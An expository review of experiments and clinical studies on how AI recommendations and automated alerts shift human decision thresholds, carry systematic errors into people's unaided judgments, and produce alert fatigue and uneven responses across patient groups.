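A machine's recommendations can shift the threshold even if the mix of cases stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received yes-or-no recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time; one also got explanations, and another got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

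Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups with recommendations had lower thresholds than the people working alone, by 0.19 in *c* with recommendations alone, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with explanations. The group without recommendations did not differ significantly from the people working alone, though it took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for recommendations alone. An employer that measured only accuracy would have missed the change in the kind of errors people made. In a forensic task, a lower threshold means more false accusations and fewer missed suspects.

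The lower thresholds were not necessarily worse, because the baseline *c* of 1.16 was very strict and the recommendations moved people towards the midpoint. Part of the shift may also have come from cautious participants simply deferring to some of the AI's "yes" answers.

Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but similar thresholds. Benk and Miller conclude from this that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public, not professionals. Similar overall thresholds also do not prove that the recommendations moved both groups equally. Showing that would require comparing the size of the shift in each group.

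The experiment had ten training decisions with feedback and ten test decisions without it. Thresholds fell between the two stages in the groups that got recommendations, with or without explanations, but not in the group working alone or the other group without recommendations. The AI's errors were not skewed against any group of people. Participants who had received recommendations never worked without them afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether their thresholds would have stayed low once the recommendations stopped.

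## Experiments that switch the machine off and test what remains

Most experiments on AI advice, including Benk and Miller's, end while participants are still receiving the advice, so they cannot separate carry-over, the effect that persists after the advice stops, from deference to the advice itself. Measuring carry-over requires a phase without the AI and a comparison group that never had it. Comparing the same people before and after would mislead, because people also improve with practice and get tired.

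Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the gap between the two groups once the machine is off the skilling effect. For a decision at time *t*, it is

skilling effect = (average outcome with the machine on until *t* but off at *t*) − (average outcome with the machine never on).

A negative value means people decide worse than if they had never had the machine. Few trials are set up to measure it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

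A negative skilling effect, where people do worse unaided after working with the machine, could mean only that they have lost skill, not that they have picked up the machine's mistakes. To test for this carry-over, researchers can build a known mistake into the machine and check whether people make the same mistake when they work unaided.

### Sorting tissue with an AI that makes one mistake

Vicente and Matute ran an experiment of this kind using the tissue-sorting task described earlier. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, and participants had to say whether the patient had the invented "Lindsay Syndrome". A mostly dark sample meant that the patient had it for half the participants, and a mostly light sample did for the other half. Everyone first had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

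The share of dark cells was 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20%. A simulated AI put a "positive" or "negative" label above each picture. The label was correct for every type except 40/60 samples (40% dark cells and 60% light), which the AI always labeled as if they were mostly dark.

Experiment 1, with 169 psychology students, tested only deference. Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

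In Experiment 2, whose results appeared earlier, 199 participants sorted 60 samples with or without the AI and then 25 more on their own. Once the AI was off, people who had worked with it still misjudged 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for the others.

In Experiment 3, each of the 197 participants sorted 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and screens told them when it was on or off. The group that started with the AI misjudged 37% of the 40/60 samples while it was on and 33% after it went off, a drop that was not statistically significant. The other group misjudged 7% before seeing any of the AI's advice. That group's error rate rose to 37% once it got the AI, although Vicente and Matute had expected the early practice to protect these participants.

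It isn't clear why so much more of the mistake remained in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 2. The AI's pattern may have been easier to pick up in Experiment 3, where it was wrong on a quarter of the samples, compared with a sixth in Experiment 2.

The mistake also spread to samples the AI had never labelled. The unaided phases included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI gave 58% of these the label the AI had given the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. In Experiment 3, the figures were 74% and 53%.

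People varied widely around these averages. If everyone in Experiment 3 had been equally likely to misjudge a 40/60 sample after the AI was switched off, their individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. It was 0.38, so some people must have adopted much of the AI's mistake while others adopted little or none of it.

When asked at the end, 58% of participants who had used the AI in Experiment 2 and 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had noticed errors in its advice. Some may have said so only because the question suggested it, and the figures don't show whether people who noticed errors were less affected. Still, the group in Experiment 3 that started with the AI went on to repeat its mistake a third of the time. Operators who know that a system makes mistakes may still not know which of their own judgments it has changed.

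### Medical students

One objection is that the participants had no medical training. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, calls the psychological design "almost flawless" but sees very limited implications for physicians and the software they use.

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated Experiment 2 with 86 first-year and third-year medical students, who might have taken a diagnostic task more seriously. They didn't resist the AI any better than the earlier participants. Students who had the AI misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples while it was on and 26% after it was switched off, compared with 1% for the control group in both phases. They also judged 76% of the evenly balanced samples in the direction the AI favoured, compared with 39% for the control group.

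The AI also seemed to help the students slightly after it was switched off. Those who had used it made almost no errors on samples that it had judged correctly, while the control group misjudged 2%. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in skill.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, an analysis of several experiments on the aftereffects of AI use, that the study's significance tests wrongly treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many answers. The 25-point difference on the 40/60 samples is probably real anyway, since it would be about four times its standard error if the students varied as much as the people in Experiment 3. The apparent gain in skill is much less certain because it rests on a difference of roughly ten errors between the groups.

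The participants were first- and third-year students, not practising doctors, and the task needed no medical knowledge. The result suggests that a medical setting and a sense of responsibility are not enough to prevent carry-over, but it doesn't show how years of diagnostic experience would affect it.

### Slow recovery or a learned rule

Vicente and Matute give two possible explanations for the mistakes that remained. People who had been leaving the work to the AI may have needed time to start examining the samples carefully again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers.

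If operators only need time to recover their attention, an employer should be able to solve the problem with a short period of unaided work. But if they have learned a wrong rule, they could keep applying it, even with full attention, until someone corrects them.

Vicente and Matute lean towards the learned rule as the explanation, for two reasons. If people were only slowly regaining their attention, their errors should have declined during the unaided phase, but in Experiment 3 they misjudged about as many of the last five 40/60 samples as of the first five. Slow recovery also does not explain why people judged evenly balanced samples the AI's way.

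Their results for the other samples give another reason. A sample with 60% dark cells is as hard to judge as one with 40%, so careless people should misjudge both. The table shows how often people misjudged each type without the AI.

| Dark/light cells | Exp. 2, after using the AI | Exp. 2, never used it | Exp. 3, after using the AI | Exp. 3, before using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
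| 60/40 | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 40/60 | 18% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| 30/70 | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

People who had used the AI were no worse than others at judging 60/40 samples, so they must have been looking at the samples. Nearly all their errors were in the AI's direction, a pattern that general inattention would not produce.

A shifted decision threshold would explain the whole pattern. The correct rule is to call a sample mostly dark if more than 50% of its cells are dark. The AI's answers fit the same rule with a threshold between 30% and 40%. People who moved their threshold partway towards the AI's would misjudge many 40/60 samples and a few 30/70 ones. They would also misjudge slightly fewer 60/40 samples and call most evenly balanced ones dark. All of this happened, though the differences outside the 40/60 row are only a few percentage points and could be partly chance.

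Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that a shifted threshold could also explain both of the medical students' results. If so, the students improved slightly on some samples because they had become readier to give the answer that happened to be right there, not because they had become more skilled. The same readiness hurt them much more on samples where that answer was wrong.

Once the AI was off, the students who had used it misjudged about 6.5% of all samples except the evenly balanced ones, compared with about 2% for the control group. Almost all the extra errors were about one type of sample and in one direction. An overall score would have hidden this pattern and made the result look like mild deskilling.

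### A wrong rule or a wrong rate

Participants could have shifted their thresholds without learning anything specific to 40/60 samples. In Experiment 2, the AI treated 40 of the 60 samples as mostly dark, when only 30 were. A participant who concluded that dark samples were common would need less evidence to call an unclear sample dark. In Wolfe's skin-lesion experiment, people became laxer in a similar way after a block with many melanomas.

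An operator who learns a wrong rule from skewed alerts misreads certain features of a case, whereas one who learns a wrong rate expects too many problems and is quicker to treat any unclear case as one. Researchers could distinguish the two with an AI that calls the same number of samples dark but spreads its mistakes randomly over all the light ones. If people still shifted their thresholds, they would have learned the rate.

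The tissue task differs from most alerting systems in other ways. The AI labelled every sample instead of marking only some cases, and half the samples were positive, although real problems are often rare. The samples also did not belong to groups that received different numbers of alerts. The experiments therefore show that people can adopt a machine's systematic mistake about something they can see, but not that people become suspicious of a group merely because it appears in more alerts.

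The task was also very easy. People could apply a clear rule almost perfectly without help, yet a short session with the AI led many of them away from it. Vicente and colleagues argue that a faulty AI could do more harm in complex decisions, where the evidence is more ambiguous. This is plausible because operators without a clear rule have less to check the machine against. But real operators may also have years of experience handling cases without the machine, which the participants lacked.

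The studies that used this task come from a small, overlapping group of researchers, so independent replications would help. One of these studies, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that warnings reduced the carry-over.

### Judgments that drift while the AI stays on

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the idea with other tasks, though mostly without switching the machine off. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

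The researchers then trained a neural network on these people's 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, the network chose "more sad" 65% of the time, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

The network favoured the more common answer because doing so could improve its predictions. People had been right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to what they would answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers with 3% of them switched, its bias was only 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it classified every set as sad. A system trained on past human decisions can therefore be more skewed than the people who made them, especially if those people often disagreed about similar cases.

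Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. After some practice, they judged sets of faces without it and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time across this baseline. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time.

Participants were deferring to the network when they switched to its answer, but their first answers also changed. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they could not have been copying it.

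This is evidence that people absorb a pattern as they go along, but it doesn't show that the pattern persists after the network is withdrawn. The network stayed in use to the end, and participants knew they were about to see its answer. They may have adjusted their first answers to agree with it because they thought it was better at the task. It is unknown whether they would have gone back to 50% without it.

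Glickman and Sharot also varied whose answers people saw and whose they thought they were seeing, with 50 people in each group.

| Real source | What people were told | Switched when the source disagreed | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant change |

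Deference depended mostly on what people believed about the source. They switched to the source's answers two to three times as often when they thought an AI had given them, regardless of the actual source. The drift in their own answers depended on both the actual source and what they believed it to be. People who thought the AI was another person still absorbed some of its bias, though they switched only half as often. Operators who rarely switch may therefore still have their own judgments affected.

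The group that knowingly saw human answers did not become more biased, but this doesn't prove that people resist bias from other people. The human answers were only 55% "more sad", compared with the network's 65%, so there was less bias to absorb. Human answers are also less consistent, which makes any pattern in them harder to learn.

### Systematic errors, random errors and accurate advice

A second task shows that people learn more from a machine's systematic errors than from its random ones. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms for 30 displays each. One was always correct, one overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average, and one made random errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

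With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were too high by an average of 2.7 points, up from 0.6 when they had worked alone. The algorithm with random errors caused no significant shift. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks. The shift was larger, at about 5 points, and grew over time, but people still took on only about a fifth of the algorithm's bias.

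The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up with five blocks of accurate advice, the error fell by 3.6 points. So learning from an algorithm can help or harm people's judgment, depending on the algorithm. An employer who hid an accurate system from operators to protect their independence might also deprive them of useful training. These experiments don't show whether the improvement would last without the algorithm, because it was on throughout.

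Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equally large effects from both. Asking operators whether a system has changed their judgment is therefore unlikely to give a reliable answer.

### When one group appears too often

Only one of Glickman and Sharot's main experiments tested people after the exposure ended. Of all these studies, it is also the closest to uneven alert frequency, because the AI showed one group too often and gave no answers about individual cases.

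The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, to make portraits of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the people portrayed, far more than their share of the real profession. Participants looked at 100 sets of six faces, with a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Next, 50 participants saw 100 displays, each showing three generated portraits for 1.5 seconds, while another 50 saw abstract patterns. All the participants then repeated the first task.

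After seeing the portraits, people chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. Among those who saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave a similar result.

So people can pick up a skew from how often a group appears, even if they get no machine advice about any member of it. Operators whose screens mostly show one group might similarly come to associate that group with the problem. The analogy is loose because participants were guessing who was likely to have a certain job, with no correct answer and no consequences, while operators have evidence about each case and often a duty to consider it. The portraits may also have only brought a familiar stereotype to mind for a few minutes.

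### Feedback, null results and delays

The medical students in the tissue experiment never found out whether their answers were right, so the AI's labels were their only outside guide. In Wolfe's experiment, feedback affected what people carried over, and it may also affect what they carry over from AI advice.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which 289 medical students diagnosed simulated cases with help from an AI. Some got only its advice, some also saw its confidence level, and others learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students later diagnosed 30 cases without the AI, all of which depended on a diagnostic criterion nobody had told them about. Their accuracy varied with the kind of support they had received, particularly whether it had included feedback.

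Cabitza and Vicente think the students had learned the hidden criterion. But the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so a student could have scored well by saying "positive" more often. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore conclude that the kind of support made a difference, but not that it taught anybody to diagnose better. The test would need harmless cases that look similar to separate learning from a greater readiness to say "positive".

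Some experiments find no clear effect once the AI is removed. In a classroom study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, an AI tutor designed to guide students through mathematics problems greatly improved their practice results. On a later exam without the tutor, their scores did not differ detectably from those of students who had practised without AI. Students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam, though the evidence for this weakened when the reanalysis allowed more strictly for the small number of classes. These results show that performance with AI is a poor guide to performance without it, but they concern skill rather than bias, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there was none.

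The biggest gap in the evidence is whether the effects persist. In the tissue experiments, the unaided phase began as soon as the AI went off and lasted only 25 or 40 samples. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a proper break, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the biases they found would last. A carried-over threshold might fade overnight or last until something corrects it.

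Corbett and Tangen tested a longer delay in a study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed. They had an AI talk participants out of a common misconception about psychology, using arguments tailored to each person. Immediately afterwards, this had worked better than a textbook correction. Two months later, participants who had received either correction still held the misconception less strongly than those who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

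An AI can therefore change what people believe for at least two months. But this AI was correct and gave reasons, which people could remember and repeat to themselves. Alerts usually come with little or no argument, so operators can learn from them only through repetition. What they learn that way might be weaker, but it would also be harder to notice and reject. Operators also receive alerts for months or years, whereas participants in the tissue experiments saw at most 60 labels.

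## Alert fatigue and learning to ignore

Over months of alerts, operators can also learn that a class of alerts is usually wrong and hardly worth reading. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where software records each warning and whether the clinician accepted it or overrode it (dismissed it and carried on).

### Too many alerts, or the same one for too long

One explanation for alert fatigue is overload, meaning that people get more alerts than they have time to sort, many of them useless. A rival explanation is desensitisation, meaning that people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless alerts, while desensitised ones might respond again if the old alerts looked different.

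*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. The reminders are the better test because the acceptance rate for drug warnings could hardly fall further.

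The results partly supported the idea that overload leads clinicians to accept fewer reminders. Their acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, which would take a rate of 20% down to 14%. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient within a year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits did not accept fewer reminders, so being busy in general did not seem to matter.

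To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders that the network introduced during the study. If desensitisation was occurring, acceptance should have started high and then dropped. This happened for only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

Neither result is conclusive. The overload analysis compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician at different alert volumes. The researchers could not check a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for useless ones. Clinicians may have learned that a repeat rarely contains anything new. Six reminders are also a weak test of desensitisation, especially among people who typically received more than 4,000 a year and may have stopped reading new ones carefully long before. But Ancker and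 colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Doctors describe something like desensitisation. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. One had read an alert properly the first time and by the next day "knew" it was irrelevant. Monthly acceptance rates like those in the New York study could easily miss a habit that forms so fast. Some doctors broke the habit after making a mistake or changing roles, but it tended to come back.

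### How often clinicians override, and how often they should

Override rates are high almost everywhere. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 95% of drug-allergy warnings and 56% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings.

Override rates for allergy warnings have risen. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes one study of two large academic medical centres where the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, and a much smaller study where it rose from 69% in 2001 to 81% in 2006. Clinicians at a university hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and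 Colicchio, 2026). That is a different hospital, so the figure does not extend the earlier trends. Override rates for interaction warnings show no clear change. Among the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the rate was 94.6% in one from 2000 and 95% in one from 2013.

Overriding is the right response to a wrong warning, so these numbers are not necessarily alarming. In Alabama, only about one allergy warning in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. In 52%, they had received it after the allergy went on record, which suggests they could tolerate it.

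Reviewers who check patients' charts often conclude that clinicians were right to override a warning. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which independent reviewers judged that over 96% of the overrides they assessed were appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy warnings and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. Each research team wrote its own criteria, which probably explains some of that spread. Reviewers don't always favour allergy overrides, though. In two Saudi hospitals, allergy warnings were the kind that reviewers most often thought clinicians had been wrong to override, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

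An override also doesn't prove that the clinician ignored the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may prescribe the drug anyway and then order a heart tracing to check for side effects. At a Japanese hospital, doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password to override a serious interaction warning, so they could hardly have done it by reflex. They still overrode 111 of 170 warnings, and Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found no resulting harm in the patients' records.

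Even so, a high share of appropriate overrides is only weak evidence that clinicians are telling correct warnings from wrong ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 warnings are correct and a clinician overrides 950. The 50 accepted warnings may be exactly the correct ones, but a clinician who accepted 50 at random would act on only two or three of the correct warnings and override the other 47 or 48. Reviewers would still call 95% of those overrides appropriate, because 95% of the warnings were wrong.

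Comparing override rates for correct and incorrect warnings would be more informative. The Alabama records allow an approximate version of this comparison, and the rates barely differ. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% of warnings when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Masud and colleagues consider habit a possible explanation. Physicians at the hospital told them informally that clinicians often anticipate a false warning and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it.

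### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is no alert. An operator's compliance should depend on the alerts' precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. In the first section's two-group table, alerts about B were right about half as often as alerts about A, but about 99% of unflagged cases were harmless in both groups. A well-calibrated operator would therefore doubt alerts about B more but be equally relaxed about unflagged cases in either group.

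*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) showed in experiments that a machine's misses reduce only reliance, which is trusting that no alert means no problem. Its false alarms reduce both reliance and compliance, which is acting on an alert when one comes. Operators who have had many false alarms may start checking unflagged cases themselves, which takes time but makes them less dependent on the machine.

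People may act on alerts about as often as the alerts are correct. Ancker and colleagues mention this tendency, which is called probability matching. Someone who finds that one alert in four is correct would then act on about one in four. This is a poor strategy for an operator who can't tell which alerts are correct. The operator should check every alert if checking is a small burden compared with missing a real problem, and none if the burden is large enough.

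False alarms can make people slower or less likely to respond to true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task like flying a plane while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with it less and did better at the flying task, which suggests that ignoring a bad alert can free attention for other work.

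A study of professionals did not find the effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data for 497 alerts at five US air traffic control facilities. The alerts warned controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% were false. If the controllers had learned to distrust them, those at facilities with more false alerts should have ignored more true ones or reacted later. They did neither, and their aircraft came too close no more often than those at other facilities.

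In the radar data, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off, which suggests they had seen the problem on their own screens and were using the alert as a backup. Operators who can't easily see the problem without the machine have no such protection if they ignore an alert. On a children's ward in Malawi, nurses ignored beeping monitors because they had trouble telling real alarms from false ones, according to *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*. Some nurses switched the alarm off or moved its limits so that it would beep less.

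Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their controllers also had fairly good alerts, of which 47% were false. Experts classified 313 of 315 similar alerts in West African airspace as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Controllers who tolerate a false-alert rate of 47% might not stay as responsive at 99%.

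### Warnings from predictive models

Most of the drug warnings above come from fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact. Hospitals now also use models trained on patient records, and these too have low precision when the condition is rare. One such model, sold by the software company Epic, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version.

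*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The researchers set the cut-off in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged then developed sepsis, about twice the precision of the first version.

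That is precision per patient. The precision a clinician experiences may be much lower, because the model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and one patient can exceed the cut-off many times. Only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the cut-off came within four hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another validation from 2026, reports a similar drop, from 14.5% per hospital stay to about 4% per score, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital can avoid many of these false alerts by silencing further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

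An alert can also be correct but too late to be useful. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* assessed the model's first version in two emergency departments. Among patients with sepsis who set off an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Clinicians who had already started treatment would have learned nothing from these alerts, but a simple count of correct alerts would include them.

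These validations measured the model's accuracy, not how clinicians responded to it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that track patients' vital signs, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some hospitals they disabled alarms on purpose.

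### When the false alarms fall on one group

When alerts are skewed, fatigue could leave one group less protected than another. Suppose an operator tracks the precision of alerts for each group in the two-group table and responds at the same rate, acting on 51% of alerts about A and 26% of alerts about B. If the operator can't tell true alerts from false ones, they will act on about 20 of the 40 real problems the machine flagged in A but only about 10 of the 40 in B. The machine also missed 10 problems in each group, so about 30 of 50 problems go unaddressed in A and about 40 of 50 in B, which also has more false alarms.

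Different base rates can also create a gap in precision, as the first section showed. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems in the sepsis study, 3.0% of visits by Black patients and 4.9% of visits by White patients met the criteria for sepsis. If the model had caught 60% of cases and wrongly flagged 6% of other patients in both groups, as it did at Emory overall, its precision would have been about 24% for Black patients and 34% for White patients. The true figures may differ, since Wong and colleagues found that the model's performance varied with a group's sepsis rate. The recorded sepsis rates may also be inaccurate, because the study counted sepsis only in patients for whom staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If staff test one group less, some correct alerts for that group will be counted as false.

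It is less clear that operators sort alerts by patient group. The Australian doctors sorted them by type, using what was on the screen. Discounting one type of alert can still harm a patient group if most of those alerts are about that group.

Something like this may have happened in New Zealand. *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice* (Leitch, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,611 alerts about patients at risk of harm, mostly from their medicines. Clinicians took action after 55% of alerts about men and 46% of alerts about women, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, ethnicity and other factors. The researchers suggest that bias among clinicians may be part of the reason. However, two of the ten alert types concerned valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm an unborn child, and only women and girls could trigger them. Clinicians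 took action after a third of the valproate alerts. They may have had good reasons to leave many of these prescriptions alone, particularly where the drug was controlling a patient's epilepsy. Without the valproate alerts, the study's counts give 52% for women and 55% for men, so these alerts account for most of the raw gap. The study found no statistically significant difference between Māori or Pasifika patients and Europeans, but it may have been too small to detect one.

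Distrust of an unreliable category of alerts might also spread to a reliable one. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) asked people to watch eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. Seven aids were always right and one was right 70% of the time. The faulty aid made people comply with and rely on the other seven less, and its false alarms had a larger effect than its misses. Légat and colleagues warn that fatigue from one kind of clinical alert may similarly reduce responses to others.

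The New York records show the opposite pattern. Clinicians there overrode nearly all drug warnings, but those who received more of these warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues had not expected this and suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains it. The result is still hard to reconcile with a strong spillover. Experienced clinicians may be better at distinguishing between kinds of alert than people who have just started using eight similar gauges.

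There is better evidence that clinicians discount repeated alerts about the same patient. When clinicians in New York had overridden a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient within the year, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted the first one. Usually nothing relevant will have changed between alerts. But if the patient's condition worsens and a repeat of an earlier false alarm is correct, the clinician is very unlikely to act on it. A group that gets more false alarms will have more patients in this position.

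The largest comparison by race found little sign that clinicians take the same alert less seriously for patients of some races. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.8 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians acted on about 15% of them. They responded slightly less often to alerts about Black patients than to those about White patients, and more often to those about Asian and Hispanic patients. These differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the specific alert and the clinician who received it.

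That adjustment would also hide any disadvantage from receiving more of the kinds of alerts clinicians ignore. Relative to preventive-care alerts, Black patients had more alerts about chronic disease and social circumstances than White patients did, and fewer about medication. Viswanadham and colleagues tried to estimate how much this difference mattered, but one of their odds ratios exceeded 10^28, so the model was probably unstable.

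How a hospital targets its alerts can change these patterns. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing*, from 2025, reports that before the alerts began, the odds of being tested were about twice as high for Black patients as for White patients. The gap remained when alerts covered only selected patients. When the hospitals offered testing to everyone, clinicians who saw an alert tested all groups at similar rates.

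None of these studies measured both how often the alerts about each group are correct and how often operators act on the correct ones. Both measurements are needed to show that skewed precision makes operators ignore correct alerts about a group. The sepsis researchers compared the model's performance across groups but not clinicians' responses, while Viswanadham and colleagues compared responses without establishing which alerts were correct.

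## Clinicians' own judgment after exposure to a model or its removal

Clinicians who dismiss nearly every warning probably learn little from them. A case from a Canadian children's hospital suggests they may learn more from a model that assesses the same images they do, even if nobody uses its answers in treatment. But in most trials that switched off simpler prompts, doctors went back to their old habits.

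### A nurse who could predict the model

Mandy Rickard is a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. She sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. She examines them by ultrasound and sends some for a nuclear scan, a more invasive test that helps show whether they need surgery.

Her colleagues built an AI model to predict from the ultrasound which children had an obstruction. They tested it in a silent trial, running it on real patients but keeping its predictions out of their care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard, who also oversaw the model, found over time that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

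In their 2024 paper "When the Model Trains You", Jethro Kwong and colleagues distinguish two forms of what they call induced belief revision. Data-induced belief revision is an unconscious intuition that clinicians develop while collecting and labelling data. Model-induced belief revision comes from seeing a model's inputs and outputs repeatedly, until clinicians can anticipate its predictions for new cases. The data-induced form doesn't require a finished model, so a skewed set of training examples could in principle affect the people who label them.

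A clinician can predict a model's outputs without agreeing with them, and might know exactly which ultrasounds it will get wrong. The case therefore counts as carry-over only if the model changed Rickard's own decisions. The evidence that it did is the falling scan rate.

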